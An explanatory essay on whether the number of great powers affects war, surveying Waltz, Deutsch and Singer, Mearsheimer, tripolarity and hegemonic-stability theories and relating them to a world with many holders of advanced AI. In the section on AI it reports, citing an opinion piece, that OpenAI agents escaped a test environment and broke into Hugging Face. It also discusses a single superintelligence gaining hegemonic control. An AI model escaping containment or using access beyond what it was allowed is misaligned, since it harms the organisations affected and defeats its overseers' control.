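# Does the number of great powers affect war? The evidence and its bearing on a world with many holders of advanced AI

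## What polarity means and why it is asked about advanced AI

Polarity is the number of great powers in a system of states. Since the 1960s, scholars of international relations have argued over whether that number affects how much war there is and how heavily states arm. Some hold that two great powers keep the peace better than many do, others hold the reverse, and since the end of the Cold War a third group has argued for a single dominant state. The question is still open, partly because there are only a handful of past systems to compare, and partly because scholars have often meant different things by "stability" and "war".

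### Poles, anarchy and balancing

A great power, or pole, is a state strong enough to rank with the most powerful in its system. There is no agreed threshold, and most scholars judge by some mixture of population, economic output, armed forces and the ability to send those forces far from home. A system with one pole is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with more than two is multipolar. Tripolar systems, which have exactly three, count as multipolar unless a study treats them separately.

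Europe after Napoleon's defeat in 1815 was multipolar because Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia each had to take the other four into account. The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union is the usual example of bipolarity, and the United States after the Soviet collapse is the usual example of unipolarity. Tripolarity is harder to illustrate. Some scholars describe the late 1930s as tripolar, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the poles, but anyone who also counts Britain, France and Japan will call those years multipolar.

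Judgements like that one matter a good deal when there are so few cases. *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), Nuno Monteiro's article on war in unipolar systems, classes the periods of Louis XIV, Napoleon and the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as bipolar or lopsided multipolar. France and the United States can look like sole great powers in those periods, but in each case at least one other state had comparable strength of a different type. Napoleon's army could not counter the British navy, and the Soviet army was stronger than any other on the Eurasian landmass. The present is just as hard to label. *Will the world ever get to a multipolar order?*, by Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, describes the unipolar world as past and a multipolar order as not yet here, but still ranks the United States first in military, economic and technological power.

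The great powers in all these systems live in anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority above states can enforce the agreements they make with one another. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that a state can therefore never be certain a present friend will stay one, so each has to look after its own security. Waltz was the most influential defender of bipolarity, and his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* shaped much of the later debate.

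States can protect themselves by balancing, which means countering a stronger rival, either internally by arming or externally by finding allies. Polarity affects which of these options is available. Waltz noted that with more than two great powers, states depend on both their own efforts and the alliances they can make. With only two, neither has another great power to recruit, so each relies mostly on its own resources. With one, there is no balance at the top of the system.

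A unipolar system is still an anarchy. Monteiro defines the sole great power, or unipole, as a state with far more power than any other but not enough to direct what every other state does abroad. He calls a state that could do that a hegemon and its system a hierarchy, to which his theory of unipolar war does not apply. (Other scholars use "hegemon" more loosely, for any dominant state that keeps order.) Monteiro ranks major powers below the unipole. They cannot match its reach but would have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He puts every nuclear-armed state except the United States in this class, including China, Russia and North Korea, so the ability to deter an attack does not by itself make a state a pole.

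### Two senses of "stability"

Much of the early debate was about which system was most "stable", which can mean either durable (the distribution of power lasts a long time) or peaceful (there is little war). A system can be one without the other. The bipolar Cold War was less durable than the multipolar system before it but more peaceful, at least between its two poles. On the usual dating, Europe had more than two great powers from 1648 to 1945, nearly three centuries that included the wars of Louis XIV, the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. The Cold War lasted a little over forty years, and its two poles never went to war with each other directly.

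Waltz changed what he meant by "stability". In a 1964 article on the bipolar world, he judged it by both durability and peacefulness, as Monteiro notes. By 1979 he defined it as durability alone, and in 1993 he wrote that conflating peace and stability had been a mistake. William Wohlforth, who argued in 1999 that American dominance would both last and keep the peace, returned to the 1964 definition. Monteiro avoids the word altogether. The claim that bipolar systems are stable therefore means different things depending on who made it and when.

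Other writers gave "stability" a still broader meaning. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to become less frequent and less intense as a system moved from two great powers towards many. They considered a system stable if it keeps its essential characteristics, no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. Under that definition, a unipolar system is unstable even if it never has a war. According to the abstract of *International Subsystems*, an article on the controversy, Waltz based his case on the relative peace since the Second World War, which is evidence about peacefulness but not durability.

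### What "more war" can mean

Durability is at least a single quantity, a number of years. Peacefulness is several, and studies of polarity measure different ones:

- Frequency: how many wars begin in a given period.
- Extent: how many states a war draws in.
- Duration: how long it lasts.
- Severity: how many people it kills. Many datasets count only deaths in battle, because figures for civilians are so much worse.
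- Arms burden: military spending as a share of national income. States bear this cost in peacetime too, so a system can avoid war for decades and still pay heavily for it.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. As an example, this section compares two invented systems, each over a hundred years. The first has two great powers, each with a bloc of smaller allies, and the second has five great powers that fight in pairs.

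| Over 100 years | Two great powers | Five great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Wars begun | 1 | 6 |
| States drawn into each war | 20 | 2 |
| Length of each war | 5 years | 1 year |
| Total deaths | 10 million | 1.2 million |
| Peacetime arms burden | 3% | 6% |

The two-power system has fewer wars but more than eight times as many deaths, so whether it is more peaceful depends on which of the two is counted.

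Even the comparison in the first row depends on whether wars are counted in total or per pair of powers. Two great powers form one pair that could fight, and five form ten, since *n* powers make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Six wars among ten pairs is 0.6 wars per pair over the century, against 1 for the two-power system. The five-power system is therefore more warlike as a whole, but any given pair inside it is less likely to fight. A citizen of a small country caught between the powers probably cares about the total, while someone who wants to know whether a particular rivalry will end in war cares about the pair.

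It also matters whose wars are counted. Monteiro sorts wars under unipolarity into six kinds, according to whether each side is a great, major or minor power. War between great powers cannot happen in a unipolar system, because there is only one great power. A study that counts only those wars will therefore find none under unipolarity, by definition. Yet by Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War ended, which he dates to 1989.

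Central wars, at the far end of the scale, are high-intensity wars among most of a system's great powers, and may threaten the survival of one or more of them. The two world wars are the clearest modern cases. Central wars are so rare that changing the definition, or the dates at which a system starts and stops, can add or remove a large part of the record. But they also cause most of the deaths, so a study that leaves them out in favour of smaller, more numerous wars has a larger sample but is less relevant.

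### Why the question comes up for AI

Polarity has become a question about AI because some people expect the technology to redistribute power between states quickly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang warn that destabilising advances could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links the same worry to the idea, dating back to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, that uneven growth between states leads to war. Its prognosis depends partly on speed, because states may have time to adapt if superintelligence arrives slowly.

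It is unclear how many parties will end up with such systems, or what sort of parties they will be. Here, a holder of advanced AI is any state, company or AI system that controls AI capable enough to change the balance of power. There might be one, a few or a great many. Today's count depends on whether we count states or companies. There may be only two such states, the United States and China, but the list of companies is longer. The Jakarta Post's opinion piece *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026) argues for taking companies seriously because seven American technology firms are on track to spend over $700 billion on AI this year, more than any military budget except that of the United States. It also describes a second anarchy forming beneath the one among states. This one is among AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal, which now cross the borders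 between organisations with no authority over them. Its main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment. One incident does not establish the much larger claim that such agents could rank as powers in their own right.

Writers on AI have borrowed the vocabulary of polarity, but they use it in a different sense, which can mislead. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether a single superintelligence will shape the future, which they call a unipolar outcome, or several will. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, draws a similar line between one agent with a decisive advantage over everyone else and many agents that compete and cooperate. "Unipolar" here suggests far more control than it does in international relations. The United States in the 1990s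 could not dictate the foreign policy of France, let alone China. A lone superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be closer to what Monteiro calls a hegemon, and *Triple Risk* describes the result of a state gaining such a position as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. Waltz thought that even nuclear weapons had brought change only within the international system, because anarchy survived them. If the system itself changed, he wrote, the past would stop being a guide to the future. The wars of the unipolar period since 1989 may therefore have little bearing on a world with one all-powerful holder of AI, while the older record of two or more rivals under anarchy looks, on its face, more relevant to a world with several.

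One simple inference from that older record is that, because multipolar systems fight more, a world with many holders of advanced AI would too. This holds only if three things are true. First, multipolar systems must in fact have fought more, on a measure that matters for the comparison. A higher count of small wars would be weak grounds for alarm about a catastrophe, while a higher death toll would be much stronger grounds. Second, the number of powers must have caused the difference, rather than something that happened to accompany it, such as the weapons of the period or the speed at which some states were overtaking others. Third, that cause must also operate among holders that may be companies or software as well as governments. The opposite inference would need just as much support. If Deutsch and Singer were right that war declines as the powers multiply, the same step from great powers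 to AI would count in favour of many holders.

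## Arguments about the number of great powers

Most of the theory on this question goes back to 1964, when Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers would keep the peace better than several, and Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite. Both sides started from the observation that a government with several rivals has to divide its attention among them. Waltz expected this to cause mistakes, while Deutsch and Singer expected it to keep quarrels from escalating.

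### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz made his argument in an article that year and developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts by arguing that two great powers can rely on themselves, because each is so much stronger than every other country that no ally makes much difference to its safety. Each also knows to watch the other. If one of them encroaches on a smaller country, only the other is strong enough to resist, so neither can hope that another country will deal with the problem.

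The balance of power is also easier to judge with two great powers, because each government has a single rival to assess. With five, each government has four rivals to assess and also has to guess who would fight alongside whom. If one of the five attacked another, each of the other three could join the attacker, join the victim or stay out, which makes 27 possible line-ups. With three powers there are three line-ups, and with two there is one. In his 1979 book, Waltz called miscalculation by the great powers the basic problem of multipolarity. In 2000 he wrote that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate.

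His main evidence was the Cold War. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* identifies two restraints in Waltz's account. Each superpower could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack (a second-strike capability), which deterred the other from attacking. Each was also strong enough to control extremists in its own camp, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, because a power that doesn't need an ally can risk displeasing it. The nuclear restraint is a weaker argument for bipolarity than the control of allies, because five states with second-strike capabilities might well deter one another too.

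Waltz admitted that bipolarity encourages overreaction, since each superpower treats every move by the other as its business. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If no small ally matters much to a superpower's safety, a superpower has little reason to fight over one. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, try to resolve the tension by arguing that two superpowers should intervene only in proportion to what is at stake, which is never much. They accept that Cold War leaders sometimes did more than that, and attribute it to perceptions and domestic politics. But if bipolarity didn't cause the Cold War's excesses, it is harder to argue that bipolarity alone kept the Cold War peaceful.

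### Deutsch and Singer's case for many

Deutsch and Singer thought that hostility builds up more slowly when there are more powers, for two reasons. The first is cross-cutting loyalties, which make an opponent on one issue often a partner on the next. With only two blocs, every dispute pits the same countries against each other, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy in general. Wayman gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but were closer than they would otherwise have been because both were hostile to Israel. The second reason is that a system with many independent powers tends to have some that are on tolerable terms with both sides of a quarrel. They can offer a neutral meeting place, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy.

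Cross-cutting ties can also make conflicts worse. A government under pressure on one issue has a reason to inflame another if that will split the coalition against it. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which was unpopular in much of the Arab world because of its communism and won friends there by arming militant states against Israel.

The other reason is that a country with more rivals has less attention for each. Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a country has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before its behaviour tends towards armed conflict. A government that divides its attention evenly among four rivals gives each only a quarter, so fewer quarrels get the attention they need to escalate. Deutsch and Singer applied this to arms races using Lewis Richardson's model, in which each side arms in response to the other.

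Waltz replied that thinly spread attention leads governments to misjudge each other. Which side is right depends partly on how wars start. Divided attention should make war less likely if the usual cause is two governments provoking each other over years, but more likely if it is a government misreading who will resist it, because the other powers may not notice the threat or make their intentions clear in time. Wars have started both ways, and neither side showed that one is much more common. The assumption that governments spread their attention evenly is also flawed. After France lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871, it watched Germany far more closely than it watched Austria-Hungary, and the existence of other powers did little to calm its rivalry with Germany.

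Deutsch and Singer qualified their argument in ways that later summaries often drop. They noted that their article leaves out radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. In their model, even multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves, though tight bipolar ones look considerably less stable in both the short and the long run. Their notes cite the historian Arnold Toynbee on the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They hoped that a move towards many powers in the 1960s would allow time to find a better basis for world order.

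Wayman thinks that the two sides were partly talking past each other, because "bipolar" can describe two different things. One is how power is distributed, and the other is alliance clustering, or how far countries have sorted themselves into two hostile camps. A system can be bipolar in one way and multipolar in the other:

| Europe | Distribution of power | Alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1919 and Hitler's rise | Multipolar | Multipolar |
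| Second World War | Multipolar | Bipolar |
| Early 1950s | Bipolar | Bipolar |
| Early 1970s | Bipolar | Moving towards multipolar |

Waltz's argument is mostly about the distribution of power, since it relies on two states being strong enough to do without allies, while the argument about cross-cutting loyalties is mostly about alliances. Both could be true. If so, the safest combination would be two dominant powers with loose blocs around them, and the most dangerous would be several powers divided between two tight alliances, as in Europe in 1914.

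### Allies that drag and allies that wait

Waltz thought that alliances in a multipolar system tend to fail in one of two opposite ways, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging and buck-passing. Chain-ganging happens when allies are roughly equal and each needs the other to survive. A state can't restrain a reckless ally by threatening to sit out the war, because the ally's defeat would leave it exposed, so a local dispute can turn into a general war. Waltz's example is 1914, when Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war or be left alone in the middle of Europe, and Russia had to follow France because a German victory over France would also have been a defeat for Russia.

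In buck-passing, states leave the work of stopping an aggressor to each other, which lets the aggressor defeat its victims one at a time. They may want to avoid the burden, or hope to come out stronger after the others have been weakened by fighting. When Germany reoccupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead. As the German threat grew, some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to the finish.

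According to Waltz, when there are only two great powers, neither can be dragged into war by its allies or pass the buck, because a superpower doesn't depend on its allies and has nobody strong enough to pass the buck to. Christensen and Snyder accept this but think his theory explains too little about systems with more than two. A theory that multipolarity leads states to commit too much or too little can explain almost any alliance after the fact, but a government can't use it to predict which mistake it is about to make.

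They solve this by adding leaders' beliefs about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier. If leaders expect attackers to win quickly, they will think an ally could fall within weeks, so they have to promise help in advance and fight all-out from the first day. If they expect defenders to hold, they will think the ally can manage alone for a while and that even a victorious aggressor will be exhausted, so waiting seems safe.

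Before 1914, most European leaders expected short, decisive wars. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France quickly and then turning against Russia, so any war in Eastern Europe would immediately become a war in the west as well. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia in the opening weeks, which made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary and more willing to take risks for it. Russia had given France only lukewarm support in a crisis with Germany over Morocco in 1911, and French leaders concluded that being abandoned by Russia was a greater danger than being drawn into its quarrels in the Balkans. During a crisis over Serbia in November 1912, Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. Some French officials even thought a war over the Balkans would be desirable, since Russia would be certain to take part.

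By the late 1930s, leaders had lived through the trench warfare of the First World War and expected any new war to be slow, so they thought they could safely stand aside and come in later if necessary. In March 1939 Stalin said that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire. Russia had taken such a risk for an ally in August 1914, when it launched a premature offensive into East Prussia to draw German troops away from France.

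Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders in both periods were almost exactly wrong about military technology, which favoured the defender in 1914 and was much more favourable to the attacker in the late 1930s. They also reject two rival explanations for the failure to ally in the 1930s. Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union can't explain it, because republican France and tsarist Russia had managed a tight alliance earlier. The lack of a common border between Germany and the Soviet Union can't explain it either, because Stalin had such a border after September 1939 and still left the fighting to others. They are less sure about a third explanation, that leaders in the 1930s avoided tight alliances because they blamed them for 1914. They found little evidence for this, but say it was not a major focus of their research.

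The theory is plausible, but it was developed to explain two cases and then tested on the same two. Other scholars have since applied it elsewhere. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, uses it to argue that rivalry between the United States and China will leave American allies in the region less room to hedge. If the theory is right, the number of powers determines only whether chain-ganging and buck-passing are possible, and beliefs about weapons determine which of them occurs. Those beliefs can change within a generation while the number of powers stays the same.

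Waltz's claim that two great powers escape these problems also depends on which states count as poles. Wayman describes how Athens and Sparta went to war in the fifth century BC after a dispute between Corcyra, a friend of Athens, and Corinth, an ally of Sparta. Athens couldn't let Corinth take Corcyra's navy, and Sparta couldn't do without Corinth's wealth, which makes the war a clear case of chain-ganging. Wayman classes the Greek system as multipolar because both cities relied on coalitions for their security, but textbooks often use Athens and Sparta as an example of bipolarity. If the system was bipolar, the war is a counterexample to Waltz's claim. If two powers count as bipolar only when they can do without allies, his claim is true by definition.

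### Balanced and unbalanced multipolarity

John Mearsheimer, like Waltz, explains war largely by anarchy and the distribution of power. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that the risk of war depends on both the number of great powers and whether a multipolar system contains a potential hegemon, a state strong enough to have a real chance of dominating its region. He calls multipolar systems with a potential hegemon unbalanced and those without one balanced. He ranks bipolar systems as the most peaceful, balanced multipolar systems next, and unbalanced multipolar systems as the most dangerous. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he uses these differences to explain why wars between great powers come and go even though anarchy is constant.

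A potential hegemon is dangerous for two reasons. It has more to gain from war because it may be able to beat its neighbours one at a time. Its neighbours know this and take risks to contain it, which it sees as encirclement. Mearsheimer applied this idea to Northeast Asia in a passage quoted on a Chinese-language blog (Wenxuecity, *John Mearsheimer 大国政治的悲剧*). If China did not become a potential hegemon, he expected American troops to leave and Japan to rearm, making the region somewhat more competitive but still balanced. If China did become one, he expected the United States to move to contain it, and he thought this the most dangerous outcome.

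Mearsheimer's distinction between multipolar systems with and without a potential hegemon weakens the simple claim that many powers are worse than two, because two systems with the same number of powers can have very different risks of war. The distinction is hard to apply in advance, because it is unclear how far ahead a state has to be to count as a potential hegemon. Germany is much easier to classify after it has overrun most of Europe. Mearsheimer also assumes that states with the means to dominate will usually try. Rosecrance, in *War and Peace*, objects that states sometimes fail to use capabilities they clearly have, and sometimes go well beyond what would be rational. He looks for the reasons in alignments, democracy, ideology and economic ties, which have nothing to do with the number of powers.

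### Counting the pairs

The simplest argument against multipolarity is that the number of pairs that could fight, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows faster than the number of powers. Suppose that each pair has a 0.5% chance of going to war in any year and that the pairs are independent of each other. The chance of at least one war in a year is then 1 − 0.995^(number of pairs):

| | Two powers | Three powers | Five powers |
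|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Chance of a war in one year | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance of a war in fifty years | 22% | 53% | 92% |

The 0.5% is invented, but any small figure would give nearly the same ratio between the columns. For five powers to be as safe as two, the yearly risk per pair would have to fall to about 0.05%, a tenth of the assumed figure. For three powers, it would have to fall to about a third of that figure.

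This gives some support to Waltz and his successors, but Deutsch and Singer never claimed that the risk per pair stays the same. They argued that it falls as each power spreads its attention over more rivals, so the total risk depends on how fast it falls. If each power divides its attention evenly, each rival gets a share of 1/(*n* − 1). Suppose first that a pair's risk is proportional to that share. Multiplying the share by the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, gives *n*/2, so the total risk still rises with the number of powers and is 2.5 times as high with five powers as with two.

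Now suppose that a quarrel only escalates if both governments are paying attention, so that the risk is proportional to one share multiplied by the other. The total is then *n*/(2(*n* − 1)), which falls as powers are added:

| Chance of a war in one year | Two powers | Three powers | Five powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per pair stays the same | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk falls with one side's attention | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
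| Risk falls with both sides' attention | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. In this calculation, many powers come out safer than two only if divided attention has quite a strong effect. Even then, the calculation leaves out the miscalculations that Waltz expected divided attention to cause.

The assumption that pairs are independent is also wrong, for at least three reasons. Alliances connect pairs, so a war between one pair can bring in several others within days, as in 1914. Some shocks, such as a new weapon, raise the risk for every pair at once. A third power can also make war between a pair less likely. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 after their forces met at Fashoda in Sudan. Waltz, drawing on the political scientist Christopher Layne, argued that they could hardly fight each other with Germany in the background.

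Dependence between pairs changes the size of wars as well as their number. Suppose each of the ten pairs still has a 0.5% yearly risk of war. If all ten always fight together, the yearly chance of any war is only 0.5%, the same as with two powers, but every war involves all five powers. If no two pairs ever fight in the same year, the chance is 5%, and every war is between two states. If the pairs are independent, the chance is 4.9%, close to that maximum. Chain-ganging moves a system towards the first case, with fewer but much larger wars, so it would look like an improvement if we counted only the number of wars.

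### Three powers

Three is the smallest number of great powers at which one can come to another's rescue or two can gang up on the third. Theorists disagree about which possibility matters more. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, summarises both positions and sides with the pessimists, who give more weight to ganging up.

Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that three-power systems are inherently peaceful. Suppose that A, B and C have 6 units of resources each, and A attacks B. If C stands aside and A wins, A will have 12 units to C's 6, and C will have nobody left to ally with. C therefore has to help B. A expects this, so it doesn't attack. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose added in 1989 that three powers are more stable than two, because when one of two powers weakens, no third party can restore the balance.

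Randall Schweller's 1998 study of tripolarity reached the opposite conclusion. C can also join A. If they divide B equally, each ends up with 9 units, so C has removed one rival and is level with the other. B has no one else to turn to. Any cooperation between two of the powers therefore threatens the existence of the third, and each has a reason to strike a deal before the other two do. Wagner's argument shows that C should prefer rescuing B to doing nothing, but not that C should prefer rescuing B to dividing it with A. That depends on whether C trusts A to divide B fairly and not to attack C next.

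Motin adds that three powers have the tension of a bipolar system without the flexibility of a larger one, because there is no fourth power to recruit and each government knows exactly who might threaten it. Waltz thought this kind of certainty made bipolarity safer by reducing mistakes, whereas Motin thinks it makes tripolarity more dangerous because doubt makes governments cautious. This repeats the old argument about divided attention, and they can't both be right unless there is a reason why certainty would make two powers calmer but three powers bolder.

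The analysis changes when the powers are unequal. In Schweller's example, A has 9 units of resources, B has 6 and C has 3. Two of them defeat the third and divide its resources in proportion to their own strength. If A and B destroy C, A gets 1.8 of C's 3 units and B gets 1.2.

| | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | 10.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| A and C defeat B | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
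| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 |

C does better allying with B than with A, because it ends up with 6 units instead of 4.5 and faces a rival with 12 instead of 13.5. B also does better allying with C, because it becomes the stronger of the two survivors. The two weaker powers should therefore ally against the strongest. The choice is the same if the allies split the spoils equally.

B and C together have 9 units, the same as A, so they can hold A off but have no obvious way to destroy it. C also has a reason not to destroy A, because if the alliance won outright, C would face a rival twice its size with no third power to call on. For this reason, Motin says that C has the greatest interest in the survival of the three-power system. The example is less alarming than the case of three equals because each power has good reason to help the victim of an attack and little reason to join the attacker.

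All of these models assume that the winners lose nothing in the war and can absorb all of a defeated power's resources. They also include little about the powers' intentions. Schweller treats intentions as a separate variable, so the same distribution of power can be peaceful or violent depending on who wants to change it. Motin relies on power alone. He also expects that when one of the three powers collapses, the other two will scramble for what remains, because whichever takes more gains a lead that the other will struggle to close.

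Motin thinks the world is tripolar today, with the United States, China and Russia as the poles, though he acknowledges that others see one pole or two. Mearsheimer counts the same three, according to India's World, and ranks the United States first, China a close second and Russia third. Given that ranking, Schweller's arithmetic implies that China and Russia would side together against the United States. Motin likewise criticises commentators who expect Russia to join the United States against China. If China overtook the United States, however, the same arithmetic would favour Russia siding with the United States.

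## Hegemony, power transition and the period since 1991

Waltz's 1979 theory barely covered systems with one great power, because he took two as the smallest possible number. Other writers studied what happens when a dominant state weakens. Three of their claims are often grouped as hegemonic stability, the idea that one dominant state keeps order and that its decline brings disorder. But the claims concern different kinds of order, and only two of them are about war.

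### Leaders, challengers and wars over who leads

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of 1929 grew so deep and lasted so long because no country took responsibility for the world economy. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes his main lesson: "for the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer". That country has to keep its market open to goods that others can't sell, lend abroad over the long term when business is bad, and act as lender of last resort in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to by 1931, while the United States had the money but did not take on the role.

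Stability of this kind benefits every trading country, including those that don't help pay for it. Suppose that stabilising the world economy costs 30 and brings gains of 100, which countries share in proportion to their trade. A country with 40% of world trade gains 40, so it will pay the whole cost if nobody else does. If five countries have 20% each, each gains only 20, so none of them will pay the whole cost alone, even though all five would be better off splitting it.

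Kindleberger's claim is about trade and lending. Meardon, in *On Kindleberger and Hegemony*, notes that the label "hegemonic stability" came from the literature that Kindleberger's idea inspired. Depressions can help cause wars, but extending his claim to war takes a further argument.

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski pictured states as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top and the states that benefit from its rules close behind. He argued that war between great powers is most likely when a challenger that dislikes those rules comes close to the dominant state in strength. Before then, the challenger is too weak to attack, and the dominant state has no reason to because the rules already suit it. Organski thought that states gain power mostly by industrialising, so allies can do little to hold a challenger back. Balance-of-power theory holds that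 two equal sides deter each other, but Organski thought equality makes war more likely because it gives both sides a chance of winning. Statistical studies of wars since 1816 have tried to settle which theory is right.

Organski's argument depends heavily on whether the challenger is dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war, while Germany came level with Britain and fought it twice. Organski's explanation is that the Americans were content with the British order and the Germans were not. That is plausible, but a rising state's dissatisfaction is much harder to judge before it has attacked anyone.

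Robert Gilpin also expected war when power shifts, and P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* places him close to Organski. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin argued that a state tries to change the international system when it expects to gain more than it would lose by trying. Few states expect that just after a great war, because the winner has settled the borders, the rules of trade and the ranking of states. Over time, some states grow faster than others, the leader spends more and more on armies and allies, and its technology spreads to its competitors, until the rules no longer match the distribution of power.

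Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, called a system unstable when economic and technological changes undermine the hegemonic state. He thought that a war involving most of the major states had usually decided who would lead. Either the leader or a challenger may attack, because a declining leader may fight while it is still ahead instead of cutting its commitments.

| | One dominant state | The dominant state declines | Several equals |
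|---|---|---|---|
| Kindleberger | Open markets and emergency lending, if it accepts the role | Economic disorder until another state takes over | Each waits for the others to pay |
| Organski | Peace among great powers | War if a dissatisfied challenger nears parity | Dangerous if any of them is dissatisfied |
| Gilpin | Stable while change costs more than it gains | Growing mismatch, which a major war usually settles | A contest until one of them leads |

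All three writers preferred one dominant state to several equals. This puts them at odds with Deutsch and Singer, and with Waltz, who expected other states to see a large lead as a threat and balance against it. The three differ most over what happens when the dominant state declines. Kindleberger thought it could hand over its duties peacefully, and Organski thought so too if its successor liked the existing rules. Gilpin thought a peaceful adjustment possible but historically rare.

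The evidence for all of these theories is thin. Britain and the United States are nearly the only cases of economic leadership, and the United States already had the largest economy in the 1920s but did not choose to lead. Wohlforth (2014) wrote in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* that most scholars had long ago stopped looking for a simple causal link between the distribution of power and war or cooperation.

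### Cooperation after the hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that American power had helped to create the institutions of the post-war economy, but argued that they could outlast American dominance, because institutions are easier to keep than to found and governments would still find them useful. With an institution in place, each government can see whether the others are keeping their promises, the next agreement is easier to negotiate, and a government that cheats on one issue risks losing cooperation on others.

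Kindleberger's problem looks less hopeless on this view. In the example of five equal countries, any two could split the cost of 30, paying 15 each for a benefit of 20 each, without either being dominant. Duncan Snidal argued more generally in 1985 that a small group can do the work of a hegemon. Each country would still prefer that somebody else paid. But if an institution reports on who has paid, and the same countries expect to deal with each other for years, each has a reason to pay its share.

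The 1970s gave Keohane some support. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, and its share of world output was well below its post-war peak. Yet the rich countries kept cutting tariffs, and in 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency to cope with oil shortages. However, most of them also relied on American military protection, so the hegemon had not really gone. Keohane's argument also works better against Kindleberger than against Organski or Gilpin, because a government that wants to overturn the rules has little use for an institution that helps everyone keep them.

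### Wohlforth's case for a large lead

The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States with a greater lead than Britain ever had in the nineteenth century. Britain aimed for a navy as strong as the next two combined. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro estimated that the American navy was larger than the other seventeen ocean-going fleets combined.

Most scholars still expected the American lead to be brief. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "the unipolar moment" in 1990 and thought that powers equal to the United States would appear in "perhaps another generation or so". Waltz and Christopher Layne expected other states to balance against the United States.

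Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, expected the American lead to last and to keep the peace, because no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States. Organski's logic leads to the same conclusion when there is no challenger. Wohlforth also argued that the lead would calm relations among the other major powers. The United States had the means and the motive to maintain alliances and institutions that ease regional disputes. Weaker states would find it easier to side with the leader than to oppose it, and once it took sides in a quarrel, there could be little doubt who would win. He saw American withdrawal as the main threat to this peace.

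In 2009 he added that a clear ranking gives states less reason to quarrel over status. He also acknowledged that the idea is hard to test because concern for status is difficult to separate from other motives.

Wohlforth predicted the following decade more accurately than his opponents did. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne (2006) conceded that no new great power had yet emerged to restore the balance. But he argued that second-tier powers could be working against the United States without having caught up with it, and that believers in American primacy had conflated the two.

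### Monteiro's small states without a patron

Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth about great powers and also thinks that wars between the unipole and major powers are unlikely, but he disagrees with Wohlforth about all other states.

In a bipolar or multipolar system, a small state that has fallen out with one great power can look to another for protection. This gives the small state some safety, but it can also turn small quarrels into confrontations between great powers. Under unipolarity there is no other great power to turn to. Major powers can deter an attack on themselves, so they have little reason to risk a clash with the unipole to protect someone else. A small state that won't accommodate the unipole (a "recalcitrant minor power", in Monteiro's term) therefore has to protect itself, and nuclear weapons are the surest way to do that. What happens next depends on the unipole's strategy.

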